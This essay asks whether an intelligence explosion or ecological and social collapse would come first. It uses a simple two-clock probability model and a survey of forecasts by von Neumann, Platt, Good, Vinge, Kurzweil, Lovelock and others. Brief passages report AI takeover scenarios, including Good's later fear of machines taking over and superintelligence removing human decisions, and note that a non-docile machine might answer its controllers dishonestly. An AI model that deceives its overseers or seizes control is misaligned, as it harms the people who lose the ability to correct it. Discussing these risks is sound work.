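# Whether advanced AI or ecological and social collapse would come first, and how each could affect the other

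## The two events and the ways they could be related

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. A collapse is a large and lasting loss of population, or of political, economic and social complexity, over a wide area. Some writers think both could happen this century, but they disagree about which would come first. If the intelligence explosion came first, it might provide the means to repair the climate and stabilize a strained society, or it might cause a collapse. If a collapse came first, it might leave nobody with the money, chips and electricity to build the AI systems.

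Neither event has a settled definition, and the choice of definition can reverse the answer to the question of which comes first.

### What would count as an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes his core argument: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. In today's terms, an explosion would be a rapid transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Many writers call the outcome the technological singularity, though strictly that term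 means the point at which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid progress as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the version it examines most closely, AI systems take over research on AI software. This amounts to a larger and faster research staff, which produces systems that enlarge it again. But ideas also tend to get harder to find, which slows progress. The paper expresses the balance between these two effects as a number, r. If r is above 1, the staff grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if r is below 1, progress slows. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty,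 and these assume that AI already does all the research. Scarce computing power for experiments, or training runs that take three months or more, could still hold the process back.

So the feedback loop could exist without any explosion. Ord allows that self-improvement might only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on whether an explosion is possible and when it might come. Any claim that "AI" will come before collapse therefore needs to specify which kind of AI, since AGI could arrive before collapse and superintelligence a century later, or never.

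### What would count as a collapse

*The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) compares the two best-known definitions of collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter requires a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", with signs such as less specialised work, weaker central control and reduced flows of goods and information. The geographer Jared Diamond requires a drastic fall in population or complexity over a considerable area and for a long time, though not necessarily a quick one. A decline lasting 150 years could therefore count as collapse under Diamond's definition but not Tainter's. Diamond's definition suits the present question better, since a long decline could ruin the prospects of AI research as thoroughly as a sudden one.

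Much ecological damage meets neither definition. The article *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives a two-part test for collapse. Something must decline, and it must fall past a threshold where society can no longer perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. Overshoot, the use of resources or production of waste beyond what the environment can sustain, may go on for decades without crossing that threshold. Economic disaster need not cross it either. Bettis and colleagues cite a list of twentieth-century slumps in which national income per head fell by at least 15% within three to eight years, and some of the countries listed did not suffer the loss of complexity that marks a collapse.

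How much warming would cross the threshold is disputed. Bettis and colleagues suggest that what they call climate ruin, a worst case for the whole world, would take at least 4 °C of warming above the pre-industrial level. Yet they also report that the standard versions of three leading economic models estimate the damage from 4 °C of warming at about 1–5% of world output, which a growing economy would make up in a few years. A reader who trusts those models would expect expensive damage rather than ruin, but Bettis and colleagues distrust the models, whose results at high temperatures rest on assumptions that data cannot yet constrain.

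*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo 2022) defines collapse as the loss of a society's capacity to maintain security, the rule of law and basic necessities, and describes it at three sizes. A "local collapse" strikes vulnerable places while the rest of the world largely adapts; the paper mentions the Syrian civil war as a suggested example. In the "broken world", collapses are widespread and the surviving cities and states suffer lasting shortages of food and water. In a "global collapse", people have virtually abandoned every large city, no functioning nation state remains and world population has fallen significantly. If Syria counts, local collapse has already come before advanced AI, so the dispute over which comes first is about the two larger sizes.

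Even a global collapse need not be an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, because survivors might rebuild. An existential catastrophe could also happen without a collapse. If superintelligent systems permanently took every important decision out of human hands, humanity could lose its potential while farms and power stations kept running. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, consider the usual definition of existential risk too ambiguous for scientific work, because deciding what counts as lost potential requires first settling what people should value. They prefer to measure catastrophes by the number of deaths, and use "global catastrophic risk" for the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. In a later book chapter, Kemp (2023)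 goes further and argues that it is not sensible to ask whether climate change is an existential threat.

### A model with two clocks

Advanced AI or collapse might come first, a common cause might bring on both at about the same time, or either might cause the other. In the simplest case, the events are merely sequenced. Neither much changes the chance of the other until it has itself happened, so only their order matters. They are coupled if one process changes the speed or danger of the other, or if a common cause drives both.

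Sequenced events behave like two alarm clocks that ring at random. Let a be the chance per year that the AI clock rings and c the chance per year that the collapse clock rings, both constant. The chance that neither has rung after t years is e^(−(a + c)t). Multiply that by a, the rate at which the AI clock rings, add up the result over all future moments, and the chance that AI comes first is

a / (a + c).

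The formula can be understood without calculus because, whenever the first of the two events happens, the odds that it is advanced AI rather than collapse are a to c.

The numbers in this example are invented, because real forecasts of the dates vary widely. If the median wait for AI is 10 years, meaning an even chance that it arrives within 10 years, then a is 0.693 divided by 10, or about 0.069. If c is 0.01, or 1% a year, AI comes first with a probability of 0.069/0.079, about 87%. If the median wait for AI is 24 years instead, the probability drops to about 74%. It drops fairly little, even though the wait more than doubles, because the median wait for collapse is 69 years, still much longer than 24.

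A c of 0.01 is a fairly pessimistic assumption, since it implies a 63% chance of collapse within a century if nothing else intervenes. Bettis and colleagues note that British and European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their yearly risk of ruin at or below 1 in 200. The model's yearly risk of collapse is about twice that limit. If c were at the insurers' limit of 0.005, with the 10-year wait, AI would come first about 93% of the time.

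The model assumes that AI will arrive eventually if collapse does not prevent it. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that advanced AI is unattainable would cut the 87% to 70%. The model also assumes that the yearly chances of AI and collapse never change, which is doubtful for both. AI research accumulates, so its chance of success in a given year should rise over time. As for collapse, *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found that premodern states' risk of ending rose over their first 200 years and then levelled off. The sample held 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, in which the archaeologist Timothy Kohler describes droughts and catastrophes as often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. The end of a premodern state is a much smaller event than a broken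 world, so these data can't give a value for c, but they do give a reason to doubt that c is constant.

### When one clock moves the other

Coupling is a more serious problem for the model, because it means a and c are not independent. AI development may raise c before any explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of vaccine. They also worry that AI systems capable of helping with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards. If such dangers tripled c to 0.03, the 87% would fall to about 70%.

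A crisis could raise or lower a, though this claim rests on reasoning alone. AI research needs chips, power stations and investors, so a famine or war that broke supply chains would presumably slow it. But a government at war might spend heavily on AI, as governments once did on the atomic bomb. The table shows both cases, again with invented figures, and adds a common driver such as economic growth, which funds data centres and increases fuel use.

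| Assumption | a | c | Chance that AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for AI of 10 years | 0.069 | 0.01 | 87% |
| AI development triples c | 0.069 | 0.03 | 70% |
| The same, and crises halve a | 0.035 | 0.03 | 54% |
| The same, but crises double a | 0.139 | 0.03 | 82% |
| A common driver doubles a and c from their first values | 0.139 | 0.02 | 87% |

The odds in the bottom row are unchanged, but the median wait for the first alarm, whichever it is, has fallen from about 8.7 years to 4.4. A driver that speeds up both processes in equal proportion leaves less time to prepare without changing the odds of which comes first. This is why writers who see a single accelerating process behind both events care more about the acceleration than the order. Some of them use equations that run to infinity at a definite date.

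The table does not account for the possibility that the arrival of superintelligence itself causes a collapse. The model would count that case as AI coming first. If superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of causing a collapse, nearly 9 of the 87 percentage points for AI coming first would be cases in which it did.

Steel and colleagues distinguish three ways climate change could lead to collapse. It could do direct damage, through drought and heat for example. It could set off political feedbacks, as when failed harvests lead governments to ban food exports and the bans spread the harm. Or it could weaken society so much that an unrelated war or pandemic brings it down. The researchers add that climate has rarely been the direct cause of past collapses, which more commonly came from several stresses at once. An AI accident that a healthy society would absorb could be one of the stresses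 in a future collapse, and it would then be hard to say which of the two events had come first.

### Coming first and coming in time

Even if AI comes first, it may come too late to prevent much of the harm. Warming depends on cumulative carbon emissions over centuries, so Bettis and colleagues describe our position as "significantly locked in". Kemp and colleagues warn of abrupt or irreversible changes at certain temperatures, and of cascades in which crossing one threshold makes crossing another more likely. If an ice sheet were going to pass its point of no return in 20 years, and the median wait for AI were only 10 years, there would still be a one in four chance of AI arriving too late to prevent it. Deaths in the meantime would be permanent even if a superintelligence could later refreeze the ice sheet.

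Advanced AI's remedies would also take time to work. Chan and colleagues expect that an explosion could bring benefits forward by years or decades, but they concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. In the two-clock model, if the remedies need D years to work and c stays constant, the chance that AI comes first and its remedies take effect before a collapse is a/(a + c) multiplied by e^(−cD). With a delay of 20 years, the 87% falls to 72%. With the same delay and c at 0.03, the 70% falls to 38%, so the remedies would probably not take effect in time.

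Collapse may not have a single date. Steel and colleagues think climate collapse might start small and play out over a century or more, with the surviving states growing weaker until further damage makes them collapse too. Advanced AI could arrive during this decline, after the first countries had failed and before the last, and then both those who expected AI first and those who expected collapse first could claim to have been right.

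### What depends on the answer

Emission cuts reduce climate damage whether advanced AI or collapse comes first. Confidence that AI will come first is a weaker reason to postpone them than it seems, because postponing is worthwhile only if AI also turns out to be safe and its remedies work before the damage becomes irreversible.

The effect of AI's pace is harder to judge. In the sequenced picture, shortening the median wait for AI from 24 years to 10 raises the chance that AI comes first from 74% to 87%. But if the faster pace also triples c, the chance falls to 70%, which is lower than it was with the longer wait. Speeding up AI improves the odds only if it raises a by a larger factor than it raises c. Even then it may be a mistake, since a superintelligence built in a hurry could be more dangerous than one that arrives later.

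The value of disaster preparation, such as food reserves and the capacity to make vaccines quickly, depends least on whether advanced AI or collapse comes first. A vaccine plant is useful whether a pandemic started in a laboratory that used AI or in a disrupted forest. Kemp and colleagues give another reason to build one early, which is that climate change could undermine humanity's ability to recover from another cataclysm, such as a nuclear war.

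## How futurist writers have ordered the two events since the 1950s

Since the 1950s, writers on the future have put advanced AI and collapse in almost every possible order. The collapse they had in mind was chiefly nuclear war in 1955 and 1965, and from the 1970s it was increasingly resource shortage and then climate change. Several of them gave dates, many of which have now passed.

### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

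In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann attributed what he called the maturing crisis of technology to the limited size of the planet. The industrial revolution had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and each of these made the others more effective. Von Neumann thought these advances had mostly made operations larger rather than faster, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Armies and companies did bigger jobs over more territory in the same time. This was fairly safe while there was more territory to expand into, but by mid-century the operations had grown to about the size of the globe.

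His main example was military. He argued that by 1940 the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a serious defeat. He expected nuclear weapons to make all existing nations as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He thought the crisis would probably grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, but he declined to say how it would end or whether there would be a war.

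Von Neumann also wrote in the essay that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. This interested him mainly as a sign that people could change the climate on purpose. For example, a thin layer of dark powder on an ice field would make the ice absorb more sunlight and melt, at a cost he compared to that of building a railway system. He expected deliberate intervention within a few decades, when energy might also be free. He didn't regard climate control as a cure. Measures taken in the Arctic could change the weather in temperate countries, so the same knowledge could be used for climatic warfare, which he suspected would make the nuclear standoff look simple.

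Von Neumann thought the same acceleration produced both the crisis and its technical remedies, so he put neither first. He also ruled out banning the dangerous technologies, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. A worldwide ban would also need an authority so capable that it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. He thought people would accept such a ban only after the disasters had happened. The remaining option he saw was a long series of small, correct decisions.

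Von Neumann did not suggest that machines would make those decisions. The computers in his essay calculate, control factories and help with planning. He is associated with the idea of a singularity because the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about progress so fast that human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quotes this recollection in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

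The forecast for 1980 is too vague to judge, although the year passed without a nuclear war. The technical forecasts were mostly wrong. Seventy years later, electricity still costs money, people still burn most of the coal and oil they extract, and no government controls the climate. He was right that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Researchers also still study how fine particles high in the atmosphere cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which he illustrated with the eruption of Krakatoa.

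### Platt and the end of acceleration

Ten years later the biophysicist John Platt (1965), in *The Step to Man*, argued that the acceleration was about to end. A colony of bacteria doubles with each generation until it starts to run out of food, and then its growth curve bends into an S-shape. Platt thought many of the century's rising curves were past the middle of the S. Travel was his clearest case. Locomotives had reached 60 or 70 miles an hour about a century before, jets flew at 600, and a vehicle moving at around 17,000 miles an hour is in orbit. Once anybody could reach almost any point on Earth within a day, going faster would make little difference.

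Platt suspected that his generation was living through the fastest change in human history, past or future, which would rule out a later intelligence explosion. He knew that computers were on the verge of great advances in recognizing patterns and learning, but he found it hard to see how these advances could change people's lives as much as existing computers already had.

He did think collapse might come before the levelling off. International crises kept recurring, and each had some chance of starting a nuclear war. He reported estimates that humanity's "half-life" was 10 to 20 years, meaning an even chance that it would destroy itself within that time. In the two-clock model, this corresponds to a c between 0.035 and 0.069, several times the 0.01 in the earlier example. If those rates had stayed constant, humanity would have had between about a 1.5% and 12% chance of lasting from 1965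 until 2026.

Humanity's survival is evidence against the estimate, but weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. Platt said that nobody could test the number objectively, and he expected the danger to fall if the nuclear powers bargained for restraints, which they later did. He calculated that cutting the risk by a factor of ten would give people 100 or 200 years to think about cutting it further. He thought that people, if they survived at all, would come through the turmoil in 30 or 40 years, between 1995 and 2005. The Cold War ended shortly before then, but the weapons and most of the turmoil remained.

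Platt's figure of 6 billion people by 2000 was almost exactly right, since the world passed 6 billion in 1999. The same calculation, a doubling every 40 years, gave 12 billion by 2040. That now looks far too high, because there were about 8 billion people in 2022 and birth rates have fallen nearly everywhere. The slowdown supports his main argument, because he had said that such growth could not last and that cheaper contraception made it possible to stop. He was also right about airliners, which still fly at roughly 600 miles an hour. But he was badly wrong to count malaria and tuberculosis among the diseases that medicine had "essentially wiped out", since tuberculosis alone still kills more than a million people a year.

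Platt's most important forecast for the question of AI was about computers. Their speed and capacity had grown about 100,000-fold in 20 years, and designers expected another factor of 10 or 100, but apparently not another 100,000 in the next 20. The forecast held for those 20 years but failed later. The fastest computer of 1965 did about 3 million calculations a second and the fastest of 1985 about 2 billion, a gain of several hundred times. By 2022 the record had passed a billion billion, more than 100 billion times the 1965 speed. Platt expected a limit because signals inside a computer can't travel faster than light. Engineers got around this by making the parts smaller, which shortened the distances, and by running thousands of processors at once.

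### I. J. Good's condition for survival

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, took nearly the opposite view in the year that Platt's article appeared. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Writers now call such a machine a superintelligence. Good was stating a condition for human survival, not predicting which event would come first. Separately, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

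Good's opening sentence doesn't name the danger. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI, takes it to be the nuclear arms race, pollution, war "and so on". He also points to events of the time, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and to Good's experience of a war in which computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat. Barrat's interpretation is plausible, but in the passages he quotes, Good comes closest to naming the dangers himself when he remarks that machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" along with those the machines would cause.

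A calculation with the two-clock model shows how much the word "early" matters. Suppose someone in 1965 had accepted both Good's forecast, with a median wait of 35 years for the machine, and the half-life of 10 to 20 years that Platt reported. The chance of the machine coming before the catastrophe would have been only about 22% to 36%. If the machine had been due in 1978, a date Good had suggested earlier, the chance would have been about 43% to 61%. Anyone who believed both Good's and Platt's numbers had a strong reason to build the machine quickly, provided it was safe.

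Good's best-known sentence describes the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. Barrat points out that writers who quote the sentence often leave off this condition. Good was relying on the machine to supply the method of controlling it, but a machine that was not docile would have no reason to answer honestly.

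*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives the 1978 date and describes how the explosion would happen. Researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. The researchers would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Medicine and other pressing fields would then make "giant strides every month".

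These remedies would cause new problems. Eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation, and efficient robots would put people out of work, so the machines would need to give useful political and economic advice to offset the problems they caused. Good wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He hoped that if the first two were American and Russian, they would meet at a summit and decide to join together. This assumes that the governments that owned the machines would allow it.

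Good missed both of his dates for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978 and 2000, partly because he expected too much of the hardware. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a biography, quotes his forecast that components would reach 10 billion pulses a second by 1978. The best-known supercomputer of that time, the Cray-1, ran at 80 million. Good thought there was probably no ceiling on machine intelligence, but he wrote in 1962 that if there was one, machines would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This fallback prediction did better, since software of the 2020s does all of these things.

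Humanity also survived the twentieth century without the machine, so either the danger was less urgent than the opening sentence of the 1965 paper implies, or people were lucky. The sentence could still be true, because it gives no deadline for building the machine.

### Good's change of mind

According to Barrat, Good wrote a short autobiography in the third person in 1998, when he received the Computer Pioneer Award. In it he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

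The evidence for this is thin but fairly good. The IEEE Computer Society, which gave the award, confirms that Good received it in 1998, but neither its published profile of him nor its longer biography contains the remark. Barrat says that nobody read Good's text aloud at the ceremony, and that he got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. The quotation therefore depends on Barrat's transcription of an unpublished document. There is no obvious reason to doubt it. Good is also cautious in it, saying that he "suspects" extinction rather than predicting it.

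Barrat calls this a U-turn, which slightly overstates the change, because Good had seen the danger from the start. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association for dealing with the risks of an ultraintelligent machine, which he still expected within a few decades.

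He changed the weight he gave to each outcome, and his view of international rivalry may also have changed. In 1962 he had hoped that American and Russian machines would unite and open a route to world government. In 1998 he saw rivalry as the reason nobody could stop. He still expected the machine to come first, but now thought it would probably cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

### Drexler and Vinge

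By the 1980s many people worried more about resources than about bombs, partly because of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study whose computer model projected overshoot and decline. The engineer K. Eric Drexler used the same title for a chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book about molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build objects atom by atom. He expected AI systems to help design them. With assemblers, he argued, people could make what they needed from sunlight and common materials and reach the resources of space, so the limits that alarmed readers in the 1970s would recede.

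Drexler still expected growth to meet limits eventually. If nothing can travel faster than light, the volume of space that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since they set out. A population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow that volume. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year of expansion, the reachable volume would grow eightfold, while a population doubling every 40 years, as Platt assumed, would grow about 33-million-fold. For Drexler, then, the technology comes first and the limits return much later, when people will have to control their numbers anyway. The weak point in this ordering is the assembler, which nobody has built in the forty years since. Drexler himself also warned that machines able to copy themselves could do enormous damage.

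Vinge gave the most explicit dates. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but the 2030 date has not yet passed. He expected AI to arrive partly because computers were getting faster and partly because competition would keep the work going even if governments were frightened of the result. Without superhuman minds, he thought, progress would leave only a surplus of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

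His novel *Marooned in Realtime*, published the same year as Drexler's book, makes the question of order harder. Its characters have spent long periods sealed inside fields in which time stands still. They emerge to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century, and they can't agree on whether it transcended or was destroyed. An empty planet is consistent with either, and the people best placed to know which event came first might be gone.

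In 2007 Vinge gave a talk on what might happen if there were no singularity, although he still thought one was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He described a future in which a nuclear war ended progress, another in which civilization repeatedly fell and recovered, and a long prosperous one in which change slowed down. The prosperous future is close to the one Platt expected. The other two show that Vinge's belief that AI would come first always depended on nothing breaking down in the meantime, and that he took the risk of a breakdown seriously.

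### Kurzweil and the chain of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the view that technology will arrive in time. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, by 2029, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He expected technology to solve energy and pollution problems along the way, with solar panels built using nanotechnology becoming cheap enough to replace fossil fuels. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates and again expected cheap renewable energy to deal with much of the environmental problem.

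Kurzweil disagrees with Platt about what happens at the top of an S-curve. He accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, as vacuum tubes did. But he argues that the slowdown creates pressure to find a replacement, in that case the transistor, which starts a new curve. Overall growth can therefore continue long after each technology has stalled. This explains why Platt's forecast failed for computers, but not why it succeeded for airliners, where nothing faster has replaced the subsonic jet for ordinary travel. Platt would presumably say that no one needed a replacement very badly. The physicist Theodore Modis raises a similar objection to Kurzweil's broader claim, arguing that real growth processes tend to follow a single S-curve and then flatten, as American oil production appeared to do.

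Kurzweil put the computing capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations a second and expected a supercomputer to reach it by 2010. Japan's K computer did so in late 2011. He also expected the same capacity to cost $1,000 by around 2020. A graphics card that sold for about $700 that year did roughly 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second, about 300 times too few, although counting the simpler arithmetic used in AI would narrow the gap. He expected brain scans to yield an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. AI had improved enormously by then, but mostly because researchers trained networks on text and images rather than copying the brain.

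His forecast for energy is half right so far. Solar electricity has become far cheaper, roughly as he predicted, though without the kind of nanotechnology he had in mind. Fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's primary energy. A cheap replacement takes decades to displace the power stations, vehicles and furnaces people already own, and carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime.

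### Breakdown first, or both together

Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, put the crises first. His essay "The Unholy Trinity, Plus One" (2009) argues that energy, environmental and economic crises are arriving together, and that the combination matters more than any one of them. A rich society can adapt to a worse climate, and a society with plenty of energy can recover from a slump, but a society with expensive energy and a failing economy would lack the means to deal with environmental problems. On this view a high-technology future can't be taken for granted, because it needs the energy and money that the crises would use up. The world economy has since recovered from the 2008 financial crash and oil production has risen, so the environmental part of the argument has held up better than the parts about energy and the economy.

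The scientist James Lovelock first expected ecological collapse to come before advanced AI, then reversed the order. He was known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In *The Revenge of Gaia* (2006) he expected this regulation to fail, and he wrote that year that billions of people would die before the end of the century, leaving survivors mainly in the Arctic. He later admitted that he had been alarmist about the timing. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted that electronic beings much more intelligent than people would take over as the Earth's leading form of life, and he thought this new age might already have begun.

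In the later book, Lovelock was hopeful because he thought these beings would also need a cool planet. Overheating would threaten them as well as plants and animals, so they would have an interest in keeping Gaia working, and people might survive as part of it. This argument gives machines a reason to prevent extreme heat. It gives much less support to the idea that they would keep the temperature comfortable for people, or need people at all, since a planet that suits machines could still be bad for growing wheat. His earlier forecast could still come true by 2100, although nothing on the scale he described has yet begun.

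In William Gibson's novel *The Peripheral* (2014), collapse and spectacular scientific progress happen over the same few decades. The characters call the collapse the "jackpot". It has no single cause or date. Droughts, failed crops, epidemics and the loss of other species together kill most of the human population. The new technology eventually stabilizes the world, but too late for most people, and the survivors are disproportionately rich and powerful.

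### How the dated predictions have fared

The table gives each writer's order of events, the reason for it, and what has happened to any dates.

| Writer | Order | Main reason | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, 1955 | Technology and crisis grow together | Accelerating technology has filled a finite Earth | Growing crisis until 1980; climate control within a few decades | No nuclear war by 1980; no climate control |
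| Platt, 1965 | Change levels off, unless nuclear war comes first | Physical and economic limits | Even chance of extinction in 10–20 years; stability by 1995–2005 | Humanity survived; computing did not level off |
| Good, 1962 and 1965 | AI must come first | Humanity needs it to survive | 1978, then by the end of the century | Both dates missed |
| Good, 1998, as Barrat reports | AI first, then perhaps extinction | International competition prevents restraint | None | Open |
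| Drexler, 1986 | Technology first, limits much later | Assemblers open up new resources | No firm date | No assemblers yet |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2007 | AI first, barring a catastrophe | Faster computers and competition | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | AI and clean energy arrive in time | Each stalled technology gives way to a new one | 2029 and 2045 | Both open; some hardware dates missed |
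| Dator, 2009 | Breakdown first | Energy, environmental and economic crises combine | No firm date | Economy recovered; environmental damage continues |
| Lovelock, 2006 | Collapse first | Overheating | By 2100 | Open; he later called himself alarmist |
| Lovelock, 2019 | Intelligent machines take over and may save the climate | Machines also need a cool planet | Perhaps already beginning | Open |
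| Gibson, 2014 (fiction) | Both at once | Many disasters during rapid technical advance | Over several decades | Not a forecast |

Good's missed dates for AI don't show that collapse is likelier to come first, because the early dates for catastrophe also proved wrong. Anyone who discounts Good's forecast of the machine by 1978 should also discount the nuclear half-life that Platt reported. If both rates in the two-clock model are a third of what people thought, the 22% to 36% calculated from the 1965 figures doesn't change.

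The comparison is also a little unfair to the pessimists, because a list of old predictions compiled by survivors will always make predictions of extinction look less accurate than they were. People would have been around to record Good's success if his machine had appeared in 1978 and proved safe, but nobody would have been left to record that the warning was correct if a nuclear war had ended the human race in 1975.

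## The case that advanced AI comes first and repairs the damage

Good and Kurzweil both argued that AI could arrive in time to rescue civilization, and the heads of several AI companies now hold similar views. The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. The ecological and social crises persist mainly because people lack knowledge or cheap technology.
2. Advanced AI will supply what they lack.
3. It will do so before the worst damage happens.
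4. Societies will put the results to use.

Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41%. Each claim can also be partly true, in which case AI would repair some kinds of damage and leave others.

### The optimists and their reasons

In October 2024 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy without missing its climate goals. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, Schmidt mentioned better batteries and lower losses in power lines, but he expected AI's needs to swamp such savings and was sure that conservation would not be enough. He thought the world would miss the goals in any case, because "we're not organized to do it", and said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

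A few weeks earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had published an essay, "The Intelligence Age". In it he promised that repairing the climate, settling space, working out all the laws of physics and similar feats would one day be ordinary, according to Capital Brief's *Altman's AI utopia*. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) gives his reason, which is that deep learning works and its makers will solve the remaining problems. That is a reason to expect better AI, but it doesn't explain how better AI would repair the climate. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more specific. He sees advanced AI as the ultimate tool for scientific discovery, and his hopes for it include new energy sources and materials.

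Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most careful version of this case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He discusses climate change only briefly. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, making emissions cuts much cheaper and removing many of the objections to them.

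MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the idea to technology in general. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's share is still so small that its growth hardly affects the sum. Once the two totals are similar in size, overall research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But they also expect that decade to bring new weapons and new ways to seize power, and they warn against leaving every problem to a future superintelligence.

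Amodei also sounded less sure in 2026 that people were ready to use advanced AI, though he still expected it to be capable of great things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a new essay in which he expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to use it.

### Which crises more knowledge would cure

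Schmidt's remark raises a problem for his own side. He expects the world to miss its climate goals because people are badly organized, and inventing a better battery would not fix that.

The best reply is that cheap technology reduces how much people have to organize. When clean electricity cost much more than coal, every government had a reason to let the others pay for it. Where solar power is cheapest, even buyers who don't care about the climate will choose it. This is Amodei's argument about cost, and the spread of solar panels over the past fifteen years supports it.

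A shortage of inventions may be only part of the remaining problem. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that almost half of the emission cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. AI could help develop those technologies, but people could make the rest of the cuts with equipment they can already buy. Stern and colleagues think AI will barely change how fast people adopt solar and wind power, since both are already cheap and attractive. They also point out that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of the investment in clean energy in 2023. African countries need loans at reasonable interest rates to buy solar panels that already exist. AI might help a little by giving lenders better information about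 project risks.

Other ecological problems vary in the same way. Biologists have long known that clearing a forest kills the species in it. People clear it anyway because the land earns more as pasture, so a cheap and convincing substitute for beef could save more species than learning more about them would.

Social crises vary even more in how far knowledge alone can solve them. Infectious disease is close to a pure knowledge problem, since an effective vaccine helps almost everybody at nobody's expense. Poverty is only partly a knowledge problem. Amodei is less confident about it than about medicine because economies are complicated and many governments are corrupt, although he notes that several East Asian countries grew by about 10% a year for long periods after their planners made a few good decisions. If good decisions matter that much, better advice from AI should help, provided that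 someone in power wants to take it.

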